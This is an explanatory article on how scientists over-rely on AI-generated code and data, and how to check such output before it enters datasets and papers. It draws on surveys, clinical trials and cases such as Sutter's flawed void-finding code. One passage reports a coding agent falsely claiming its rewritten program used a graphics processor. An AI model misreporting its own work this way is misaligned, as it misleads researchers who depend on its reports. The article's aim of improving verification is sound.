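# Over-reliance on AI in professional work, and how to check AI-generated code and data before they enter scientific records

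## What over-reliance is, and how AI output gets into a scientific record

Over-reliance on AI means accepting AI output that is wrong. It became a practical problem for science when people began using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write analysis code, read documents, label records and fill in missing values. Some of that work enters the scientific record, meaning the papers, datasets, databases and archived code that later researchers treat as established. Some of it enters official datasets, which bodies such as statistical agencies and reference archives issue or curate, and whose figures others use without deriving them again. An error in the scientific record or an official dataset affects everyone who uses it, and most users cannot go back to the source to find the error.

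The cosmologist Paul Sutter gave a first-hand account of such an error in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, 2026). More than a decade earlier, he had built VIDE, a program that finds cosmic voids, the vast empty regions between galaxies, in galaxy survey catalogues. Over several weeks, coding agents rewrote its core. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it, reads the result and changes files, with little human input between steps. The new version ran 10 times faster, could handle surveys 100 times larger, and used a new method for dealing with the gaps, masks and irregular boundaries in real data. The agents also made the plots and drafted the commentary.

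In February 2026 Sutter presented the new version to his collaborators. Ten minutes in, one of them asked twice about the edges of the survey, and Sutter saw that the edge handling was wrong, along with everything computed from it. Edges are hard to handle because a catalogue holds no galaxies where the telescope did not look, so a program has to tell unobserved sky from empty space. Sutter describes the fault only as subtle. It was a silent error, which means it produced a plausible result and no error message.

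He had 20 years of training, and the algorithm was his own. He had looked at the agents' reasoning as they worked, and writes that he never felt "a flicker of doubt". He estimates that a couple of hours with the new method would have exposed the fault. This is one man's recollection in an essay that argues for a position, so it cannot show how often such errors happen, but it does show that an expert can miss a serious error despite doing some checking along the way.

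Many scientists could now have the same experience. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covers 868 researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Of the 760 who reported how often they used generative AI for research code, the largest group answered "sometimes". The group that used it most of the time or always was about the same size as the group that had never tried it or had stopped using it. The respondents came from mailing lists and online communities, so these proportions do not generalize to all scientists. When the survey was run in July and August 2025, only 17 of 609 users named Claude Code or Cursor, two tools built around agents, as their main tool. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of work Sutter describes.

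### Two ways to be wrong about AI output

In the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues describe over-reliance as a habit: users accept generated code uncritically, without verifying or understanding it. The definition used here concerns the outcome instead. A researcher who pastes in unread code that happens to be right has taken a risk, but nothing wrong has entered the record. A researcher who reads every line and still passes a wrong one has over-relied, however careful the reading. The outcome can be counted, and counting it takes two rates:

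- over-reliance rate = P(accept | wrong) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- under-reliance rate = P(reject | right) = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Under-reliance, the rejection of output that is right, costs time and can cost data, since a rejected value may end up as a blank.

Suppose an AI system supplies 1,000 values, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 20 of the wrong values and rejects 95 of the 950 right ones. The over-reliance rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and the under-reliance rate is 95 ÷ 950, or 10%. Of the 875 values the reviewer accepted, 20 are wrong, or about 2.3%. Users of the dataset care about this error rate, but it is low more because the AI system was accurate than because the reviewer caught its errors. At the same over-reliance rate, the reviewer would accept 120 wrong values from a harder batch that contained 300.

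The two rates also have to be read together, because one alone cannot show whether a review distinguishes right values from wrong ones. If it does not, the rates add up to 100%. Someone who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, and these are reversed for someone who rejects everything. A reviewer who approves 70% of values without looking at them will have an over-reliance rate of 70% and an under-reliance rate of 30%. The rates for the reviewer in the example, 40% and 10%, add up to 50%, so that review does distinguish right from wrong to some extent.

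Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A researcher can plant errors in an experiment, but in ordinary work nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone checks them against the source. This is why much of the checking in later sections starts from a sample of records or from inputs with known answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking and judging for oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance, but not the only one. A reviewer can check carefully, without deferring to the machine, and still miss an error because nothing on the screen reveals it. Telling people to be more sceptical may help against automation bias, but it will do little for a reviewer who lacked the information to see the error.

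The usual goal is calibrated trust. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty summarise the research on automation as holding that a person's reliance should match what the system can do, rather than be as high as possible. Trust therefore has to be calibrated for each task, because the same model may convert date formats almost without fault and mishandle the boundary of a survey. Sutter still uses AI agents and reports that he has not written a line of code himself since January, but he now distrusts all of their output until he has tested it. Taken literally, this is uniform distrust rather than calibration, but it is a sensible starting point for someone who has not yet measured where the agents fail.

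### The route from source to record

An observer writes a temperature reading, 21.4 °C, in a station logbook, or a sensor stores it in a file. The reading then passes through about seven steps before another scientist can use it in a climate dataset. At each step, AI can write the code that handles the reading or supply the value itself.

| Step | What happens to the reading | AI writes the code | AI supplies the value |
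|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in | It becomes a cell in a table | A program that reads the sensor's file format | A model looks at the scanned page and returns 21.4 |
| Cleaning | Duplicates go, units change, missing-value codes become blanks | The filter and conversion rules | A model fills a gap or "corrects" an odd figure |
| Joining | It acquires the station's name, position and height | The merge of two tables | A model decides that two spellings mean one station |
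| Analysis | It enters a monthly mean or a trend | The statistics | A model assigns a label, such as the type of weather |
| Output file | It gets a column name, a unit and a number of decimals | The export script | Seldom |
| Deposit | An archive receives the file and a form that describes it | A script that completes the form | A model writes the description or states the units |
| Reuse | Other people build on it | Their own programs | Their own models |

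(A missing-value code is a number such as 99.9 or -999 that a file uses to mean "no reading".)

Much of the AI use happens in the early steps. O'Brien and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, analysed 506 usable accounts in which researchers each described one task they had given to an AI tool. Data handling was the most common, with 121 accounts, compared with 55 for statistical analysis. It included loading specially formatted files from microscopes, telescopes and biomedical imaging instruments, removing duplicates, merging tables, turning text into dates and applying imputations, which are rules for filling gaps. Researchers tend to regard this as preparation for the real work, and may describe it in only one sentence of a methods section. But errors in data handling carry through to every later step, however good the statistics are.

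Code and values need different checks because they go wrong in different patterns. A program applies one rule to every record, so an error in the rule affects every record the rule touches, such as all the voids near a survey edge or every reading from a station that reports in Fahrenheit. The researcher can read the rule, which normally gives the same result each time, and can test it by running it on an input whose correct output is already known (a known-answer test). Once somebody finds the fault, fixing the rule and rerunning the program corrects the whole dataset.

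When a model supplies values one by one, there is no such rule to inspect. The model may read 21.4 correctly on one page and misread it as 27.4 on the next, where the ink has run. One correct value is weak evidence that the next is correct, and fixing one error does not fix the others. The checker therefore has to compare a random sample of records with the source and count the errors. These human-checked records form a gold sample, and the error rate found in it estimates the error rate in the remaining records.

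Some work falls under both headings. An agent may write a script that sends each of 50,000 scanned pages to a language model and stores the replies. The replies can be wrong even if the script works as intended, and the script can file correct replies under the wrong station. Such a project needs both checks, because passing one doesn't show that it would pass the other. Imputation can fall under either heading. A formula that fills a gap with the mean of the two neighbouring days is code, but a figure that a chatbot proposes for the gap is a supplied value, even if both end up in the same column.

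### How many errors are left

The number of wrong entries that reach publication depends on three quantities:

wrong entries left = records × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If a model produces 50,000 records with an error rate of 2%, 1,000 of them are wrong. Checks that catch and correct 90% of the errors leave 100 in the released dataset. That number doubles to 200 if the error rate rises to 4%, or if the error rate stays at 2% but the checks catch only 80% of the errors. When checks already catch most errors, a small drop in the share they catch can leave as many errors in the dataset as doubling the model's error rate.

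The share caught combines how much people look at with how well they look. If reviewers examine every record, it equals one minus their over-reliance rate. If they examine a random fifth of the records and catch 90% of the errors there, the share caught is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and 820 wrong entries remain. A team may honestly report that its review catches nine errors in ten and still publish most of them. (A sample can do more than this if its result leads the team to reject or redo the whole batch.)

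Under-reliance creates extra work for reviewers. If 49,000 entries are correct and the under-reliance rate is 5%, reviewers who see every record will question 2,450 correct values as well as the 900 real errors, so nearly three-quarters of their queries will be false alarms.

For code, the formula gives an average that may never occur. Suppose a faulty rule affects 2% of the records and the tests have a 90% chance of exposing it. The expected number of wrong entries is again 100, but the actual number is either zero, if someone finds the fault and corrects every record, or 1,000. Errors from a single rule also point in the same direction more often than scattered misreadings do, so they are less likely to cancel out in an average and more likely to be mistaken for a real finding.

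The same quantities help determine whether a check is worth making. If a published error takes five hours to trace and repair, then at a 2% error rate a check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of 5.4 minutes per record. The check is therefore worth making if it takes three minutes, but not if it takes ten. For an official dataset, five hours is almost certainly far too low, because every user who built on the wrong value has work to redo, and most of that work never appears in the budget of the team that decides how much to check.

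The formula does not count missing records, because an absent entry cannot be marked wrong. For example, the daily COVID-19 figures for England omitted 15,841 positive cases from 25 September to 2 October 2020. According to Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the loss occurred in the process that loads laboratory results into the reporting dashboards. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reports that the agency later confirmed some files had exceeded a maximum size. Press reports identified the files as Excel spreadsheets. A reviewer who compared every published case with its laboratory result would have found them all correct. Finding this kind of loss requires comparing the number of records that went in with the number that came out.

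### Errors before generative AI

No language model was involved in the English undercount, and people were putting unchecked code into scientific records long before such models existed. One of the best-documented cases involves Geoffrey Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in California. His group published structures of two bacterial proteins, MsbA and EmrE, that carry substances across cell membranes. Proteins of this type contribute to drug resistance, and the structures attracted wide attention.

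The group used X-ray crystallography, which infers the arrangement of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Some scattered beams come in pairs with slightly different intensities, and the sign of that "anomalous difference" helps to tell the true structure from its mirror image. In *Retraction for Ma and Chang, Structure of the multidrug resistance efflux transporter* (2007), Ma and Chang explain that an in-house program had changed the sign, and that they had determined the structure "in the incorrect hand". Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, reports that Chang traced the fault to about 10 lines of software. "I didn't question it then," Chang said of the program's output. He had used the software and the first structure, published in 2001, in four later studies. All five papers were retracted, after 729 citations.

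The damage also reached the Protein Data Bank, the archive that biologists consult for protein structures. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) lists five entries that had to move to the archive's section for obsolete entries. The work also had faults beyond the sign error. A later review, *Structures of ABC transporters*, calls the work on MsbA careless more generally, so better testing of one program might not have saved every result.

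Some specialists had doubts from the start, because biochemical data pointed to a different shape. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski that his group knew the structure was wrong "but couldn't prove why". Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof in September 2006, five years after the first paper, when they published the structure of a related protein. In the meantime, referees had come to judge other people's work against the wrong structures. David Clarke of the University of Toronto, who had served on grant panels, recalled that applicants whose preliminary results disagreed with Chang's papers had "a rough time", according to a report in *Science* quoted in the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions* (boscoh, 2007).

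In both Chang's case and Sutter's, an able specialist got a plausible result from a program whose output seemed to need no checking. Sutter's error was found within ten minutes because a colleague questioned the method before others had built on the result. Chang's results had already been deposited and reused by the time the error was found.

Archives still contain smaller errors made by people. *Validation of helical symmetry parameters in EMDB* examined entries in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank for structures that repeat along a helix. Depositors report the turn and the climb from one unit to the next. In several entries these two values had apparently been swapped, and the most common error was a wrong sign on the turn. The study attributes many of the swaps, and perhaps some of the sign errors, to typing mistakes at deposit. Systematic testing is also not the norm for research code,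 so AI users who skip it are not departing from usual practice. Only 28.7% of the researchers in the 2026 paper by O'Brien and colleagues regularly used unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of a program, for their research code in general.

A fair assessment of AI therefore compares it with what people actually do, on the same records and with the checking each would get in practice. Suppose typists copying the 50,000 records make errors in 1% of them, and a quick proofread catches half. That leaves 250 wrong entries. An AI system with twice the error rate leaves 100 if reviewers catch 90% of its errors, but 600 if its output looks so clean that they catch only 40%.

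## Why skilled people let wrong AI output through

Most experiments on how people review AI output have studied doctors, recruiters and commercial programmers rather than scientists. The experimenters often plant errors so that they know which output is wrong. Evidence about scientists comes mainly from surveys, which record what people say they do.

### Checking costs effort and accepting is free

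Accepting a block of generated code takes a few seconds. Checking it means working out what the right result would look like, which is often the work the researcher hoped to avoid. If the tool is usually right, most checks find nothing. When a skipped check lets an error through, the error causes problems later, often for someone else.

In a 2026 paper, O'Brien and colleagues analysed their 2025 survey of researchers. Each respondent had described a task and explained how they decided that the AI tool's output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 21 were too vague to classify. The team labelled each of the other 506 with every check the respondent mentioned.

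| Check mentioned | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
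| Used a test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 10 | 2.0% |
| Worked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with a second AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mention only one check. Whether one is enough depends on the task. Someone who asked for thicker lines on a graph can see whether the lines are thicker, and O'Brien and colleagues avoid calling such people careless. But a data merge that loses a fifth of the weather stations can run without an error. Running the code was the only check reported in 26 of the 121 accounts of data handling and 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging. In debugging, if an error message disappears, the fault may be gone, or the program may just no longer report it. One respondent admitted that the longer and more complicated a piece of code gets, "the less I read it".

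Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their confidence in their own evaluation of the output was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or to how many (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task without AI (0.30). A colleague who says the code is fine may therefore be expressing trust in the tool and in themselves more than reporting what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that respondents may have left out checks they did make, or that trust may partly replace checking, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

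People with more years of programming experience were more confident in their ability to evaluate the output, but they did not report using more kinds of checks. Those with less than about four years' experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to rate themselves above the tool.

Respondents described these episodes from memory and may have forgotten checks or thought them too obvious to mention, so the percentages are lower limits on what people did. Most respondents worked at US universities, and 61.7% named ChatGPT as their main tool. Few used coding agents, which can write and run tests without being asked, so a similar survey of agent users might find many more tests and much less reading.

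O'Brien and colleagues took the format of these questions from a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025). Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical evaluation of its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The workers also said their effort had shifted from producing material to verifying and integrating the AI's output. The survey cannot show that trust caused the lighter checking, because people may trust a tool most on easy tasks, where light checking is reasonable.

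Feeling productive is also an unreliable sign that generated code is correct. In the larger survey of 868 researchers, O'Brien and colleagues found that the best predictor of how productive researchers felt was the number of lines of generated code they typically accepted at once. The survey did not measure whether those lines were correct.

People also rely more on AI when its output is harder to check. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 quantitative and experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It cites an earlier review, by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which concluded that undue trust becomes more likely as it gets harder to verify that an automated system is working properly. This is a problem for science, where people often write a program because nobody knows the answer yet.

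### Fluent output looks checked

Tidy code with sensible names and helpful comments used to suggest that its author had gone over it several times. A language model writes code this tidy on the first attempt, whether or not the logic is right. This could mislead a reviewer, but the evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the effect of fluent, assured language as a plausible concern that the studies it identified did not test directly.

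There is good evidence that trained people follow wrong advice when it is plausible. In a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw the original recommendations, and half saw a version in which the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

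That difference is an average over all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

The trial had no group working without AI, so physicians in the flawed group could have scored lower either because wrong advice misled them or because they lacked the correct advice the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that helps to separate these explanations. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved without advice.

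### Attention falls as the tool improves

A reviewer who has checked 200 values and found them all correct will expect the next one to be correct, and will usually be right, so it is reasonable to put less effort into checking it. This becomes a problem when there are many records, because even a very accurate tool then makes hundreds of errors, and a reviewer who has stopped looking will pass nearly all of them.

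In a field experiment described in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School asked 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with a system that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told them beforehand which kind they had. Recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% system. They spent longer on each application, checked the system's output and learned where it was weak, while those with the more accurate system worked faster and delegated more to it.

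The less accurate system can leave fewer errors in the final work because people may catch a larger share of its mistakes. Dell'Acqua's result means that a system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the accuracy of the system and its reviewer together, though he does not recommend using worse AI. The people in his study also knew the system's accuracy in advance, whereas a scientist usually has to guess it from recent experience.

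Recent experience with an AI system can mislead its users. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which made the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
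|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the last 40 images, so these figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The results are still a concern for anyone who plans to check the first few outputs closely and then trust the rest, because the system's early accuracy was part of what made these radiologists trust it.

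### Output arrives faster than people can review it

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

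The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

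Taken together, these figures show that people had not stopped reviewing. A 21% share of 3.1 times as many pull requests is about two-thirds more commented pull requests than before. Over the same period, though, the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. (Both estimates assume that the percentages and the growth in volume start from the same period.)

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. If lighter review had let through much more bad code, both measures should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that changes labelled as AI-written may tend to be safer ones, and that neither measure captures every defect or shows how hard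 the code will be to maintain.

A flat revert rate is less reassuring for scientific data than for a commercial product. When a product feature stops working, customers complain and someone reverts the change. A silent error in a dataset produces no visible failure for users to report. In the membrane protein case, it took five years for anyone to prove that the structure was wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments per line were far lower for accounts that run many automated agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports an analysis by Zhong et al. of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for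 human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers therefore don't seem to approve AI-written code faster than other code; the problem is that they review a smaller share of it.

Research groups rarely have even this much review. In the survey, researchers mentioned another person looking at the result in only 10 of 506 accounts. A scientist working alone with an agent is both the author and the only reviewer, and also wants the result quickly.

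### The skills needed for checking can weaken

To check code, people must be able to read it, predict what it will do and work out why when it does something different. They build these skills largely by writing and debugging code themselves. The worry that automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it is much older than generative AI. Bodkin and colleagues trace it to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who argued that people become less able to oversee a system as it takes over more of their work.

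The most direct evidence on programming comes from a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Shen and Tamkin concluded that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities" (quoted in Bodkin and colleagues). They found no significant average gain in efficiency. The result is easier to believe because Anthropic sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

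The participants were learning something new, so the experiment shows that people failed to build a skill, but it doesn't show how quickly an expert with 20 years of practice would lose one by not using it. For a research group, the failure to learn may matter more, because students do much of the programming. Student research assistants wrote 40.5% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues analysed. A student who learns a data-analysis library through an AI assistant may finish the project unable to check the assistant's output, and be supervising other people's work a few years later.

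Experts may stop checking a model's work before they lose the ability to check it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's impression from an unusually automated workplace. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which people who relied on a language model recalled less of their essays and felt less ownership of them. Neither source shows a loss of skill, but a person who can't remember how an analysis works will struggle to notice when it goes wrong.

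### What reduces over-reliance, and what it costs

One remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with AI decision aids. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, requiring people to engage with the task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Someone checking transcribed weather records would write down the temperature from the scanned page before looking at the model's value, so that the model's value couldn't influence how they read a smudged digit. This takes nearly as much work as transcribing by hand. At one minute per page, 50,000 pages would take more than 800 hours, while a sample of 500 would take a little over eight. The method therefore suits samples and high-stakes decisions better than routine work.

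Making checks easier addresses the cause more directly, since people rely on AI more when checking is hard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that coding tools should provide a small, easily inspected dataset with each piece of generated code, so that the researcher can see what the code does to it. They also suggest that tools show which checks have been done, such as comparing the output with known values. Nobody has yet shown how much these proposals would help. A few respondents already do something similar by hand. One made two small files for which the answer was easy to work out and ran the code on them. This takes some preparation, but the researcher can reuse the files every time the code changes.

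Warnings can also help, depending on what they mark. O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier work in which marking likely errors in generated code drew programmers' attention to them, but highlighting words the model had given a low probability did not change programmers' behaviour.

A successor to the physician trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a stronger warning. It randomized 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups to evaluate six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, both based on the average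 judgment of three language models from different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval is wide, and the trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it cannot show which part worked. The method also moves some of the trust from one AI system to three others. If those three make the same mistake as the first, a green light will appear beside a wrong answer. A physician who has learned to rely on the lights may then check that answer less closely than one who never had them.

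Explanations from the AI do less to prevent over-reliance than one might expect. Romeo and Conti conclude that they often make users more accepting of a system without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations could increase reliance whether or not the AI was right. Programmers commonly ask the model that wrote the code to explain it, but a clear account of what the code is meant to do can sound convincing even when the code does something else. Romeo and Conti see more promise in designs that require people to engage and verify for themselves.

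The effect of training is less clear. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. But everyone in that trial had taken the course, so there is no untrained group to compare them with, and the training may still have helped.

People also check more and show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions, according to an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits" for companies that develop AI. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, and work on it would stop until they could. The audits remain a proposal, and they would take up the time of skilled people, who are already scarce.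 A research group could try a smaller version by asking whoever submits a dataset to explain each filter and conversion to a colleague without using AI.

### Refusing good output also has a price

All of these remedies make people slower to accept AI output, much of which is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had a language model and conventional resources with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

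The physicians with the model thus gained almost nothing from it, though it could have helped them a great deal. Some may have seen the right answer and rejected it, which is under-reliance. Others may never have seen it because they asked the wrong question. Training may help more with this problem than with over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI, or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

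We can calculate the trade-off for a dataset from the two reliance rates. Suppose the reviewer of 1,000 values, 50 of them wrong, gets a stern warning that halves the over-reliance rate from 40% to 20% but doubles the under-reliance rate from 10% to 20%. The reviewer now accepts 10 wrong values instead of 20, but rejects 190 right ones instead of 95. Of the 105 additional values rejected, 95 are right.

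Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the rejected values. If someone looks each one up in the source, at three minutes per value, the extra work takes about five and a quarter hours, or roughly half an hour per error removed. That saves time if a published error takes five hours to repair. If rejected values become blanks instead, the dataset loses 95 good readings to avoid 10 bad ones. The lost readings may not be random, because reviewers are more likely to doubt values that look odd. A suspicious reviewer of temperature records, for example, may delete the hottest days of a real heatwave.

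## Setting up the work so that it can be checked

How hard AI output is to check depends largely on what the researcher does before the AI writes anything. A reviewer cannot tell whether code treats a missing reading correctly if nobody wrote down how to treat one. If an agent can overwrite the raw files, there may be no original to compare with. But preparation also takes time, and some work deserves more of it than other work.

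### How much checking the work deserves

On average, a check pays for itself if

probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a research group thinks an AI-written analysis has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. A check would catch such an error 60% of the time, and catching it before publication would save 200 hours of reruns, corrections and other people's wasted work. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 200 = 6 hours, so it is worth making if it takes three. Nobody can estimate the chance of an error precisely, but the check would still break even if that chance were only 2.5%. The time counted for the check should include time spent on false alarms.

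Further checks save less time than the first. An analysis that passes the first check has about a 2% chance of still containing an error. A second check that also catches 60% of errors would save about two and a half hours on average, and less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. A second check that takes three hours would therefore use more time than it saves. If an error found late would waste 5,000 hours, however, the second check would save about 60 hours on average. Several layers of checking are therefore justified for an official dataset but not for most other work.

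The table applies the same 5% and 60% to three kinds of work. The losses are only illustrations.

| Kind of work | Loss from a late error | Average saving from one check | Sensible preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway plot | 1 hour | About 2 minutes | A copy of the data, and a look at the plot |
| Published result | 200 hours | 6 hours | A written specification, tolerances, some hidden answers, read-only raw data, version control, a log |
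| Official dataset | 5,000 hours | 150 hours | All of the above, plus an archived software environment, a hash for every released file and a trail from each value back to its source |

Work can move from one row to another, as when someone makes a plot in ten minutes for a group meeting and six months later it is in a paper. The astronomer Rory Barnes has built a safeguard against this into vaibify, a free program for supervising coding agents, which he describes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026). Researchers can experiment freely in its "sandbox" mode, but nothing they make there counts as verified until they turn it into a formal project with defined steps and tests. A group without such software can adopt the same rule by having somebody rerun a throwaway result from the raw data, with the full preparation, before it goes into a paper.

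### Writing down what would count as right

*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to specify what the code must do before asking for it, including the inputs, expected outputs, constraints and unusual cases. Otherwise the model fills the gaps with its own assumptions, and the reviewer has to decide what is right after seeing an answer that looks plausible.

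For a program that computes monthly mean temperatures, a short specification might contain these lines:

- The input is daily readings from 300 stations. Fourteen of them, listed by name, report in Fahrenheit.
- At every station, -999 means "no reading". At Celsius stations, 99.9 means the same. At Fahrenheit stations, 99.9 is a real temperature.
- The program removes missing-value codes before it converts units.
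- A month with fewer than 25 readings gets a blank.
- Every input record contributes to a mean or appears in a list of rejected records, with a reason.

Each line prevents a particular silent error. For example, if the program converted units first, -999 would become -572.8 and a filter for -999 would miss it. The last line would expose the kind of data loss that affected the English COVID-19 figures.

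The specification also needs acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions. Barnes contrasts a request to make the results "statistically robust", which a reviewer can't check, with one that names the method for estimating the model's parameters and the minimum length of each run.

Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, one of Bridgeford's colleagues, describes in The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* how a measurable criterion helped him catch a false claim. He had asked Claude Code to make a brain-imaging program run faster by using his Mac's graphics processor. Claude reported that the new version used the processor, but a quick test showed that it did not and that it was much slower than the original. Poldrack then spent several hours debugging before learning that the algorithm he had supplied could not work on that processor. Comparing the two versions' speed was easy, but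 it would not have revealed a mistake in the statistics.

For statistical work, the specification should name the test. In *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, Auslander (2026) says the researcher should choose the test and commit to it before the analysis begins, because a language model makes it easy to keep trying analyses until one gives a significant result. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

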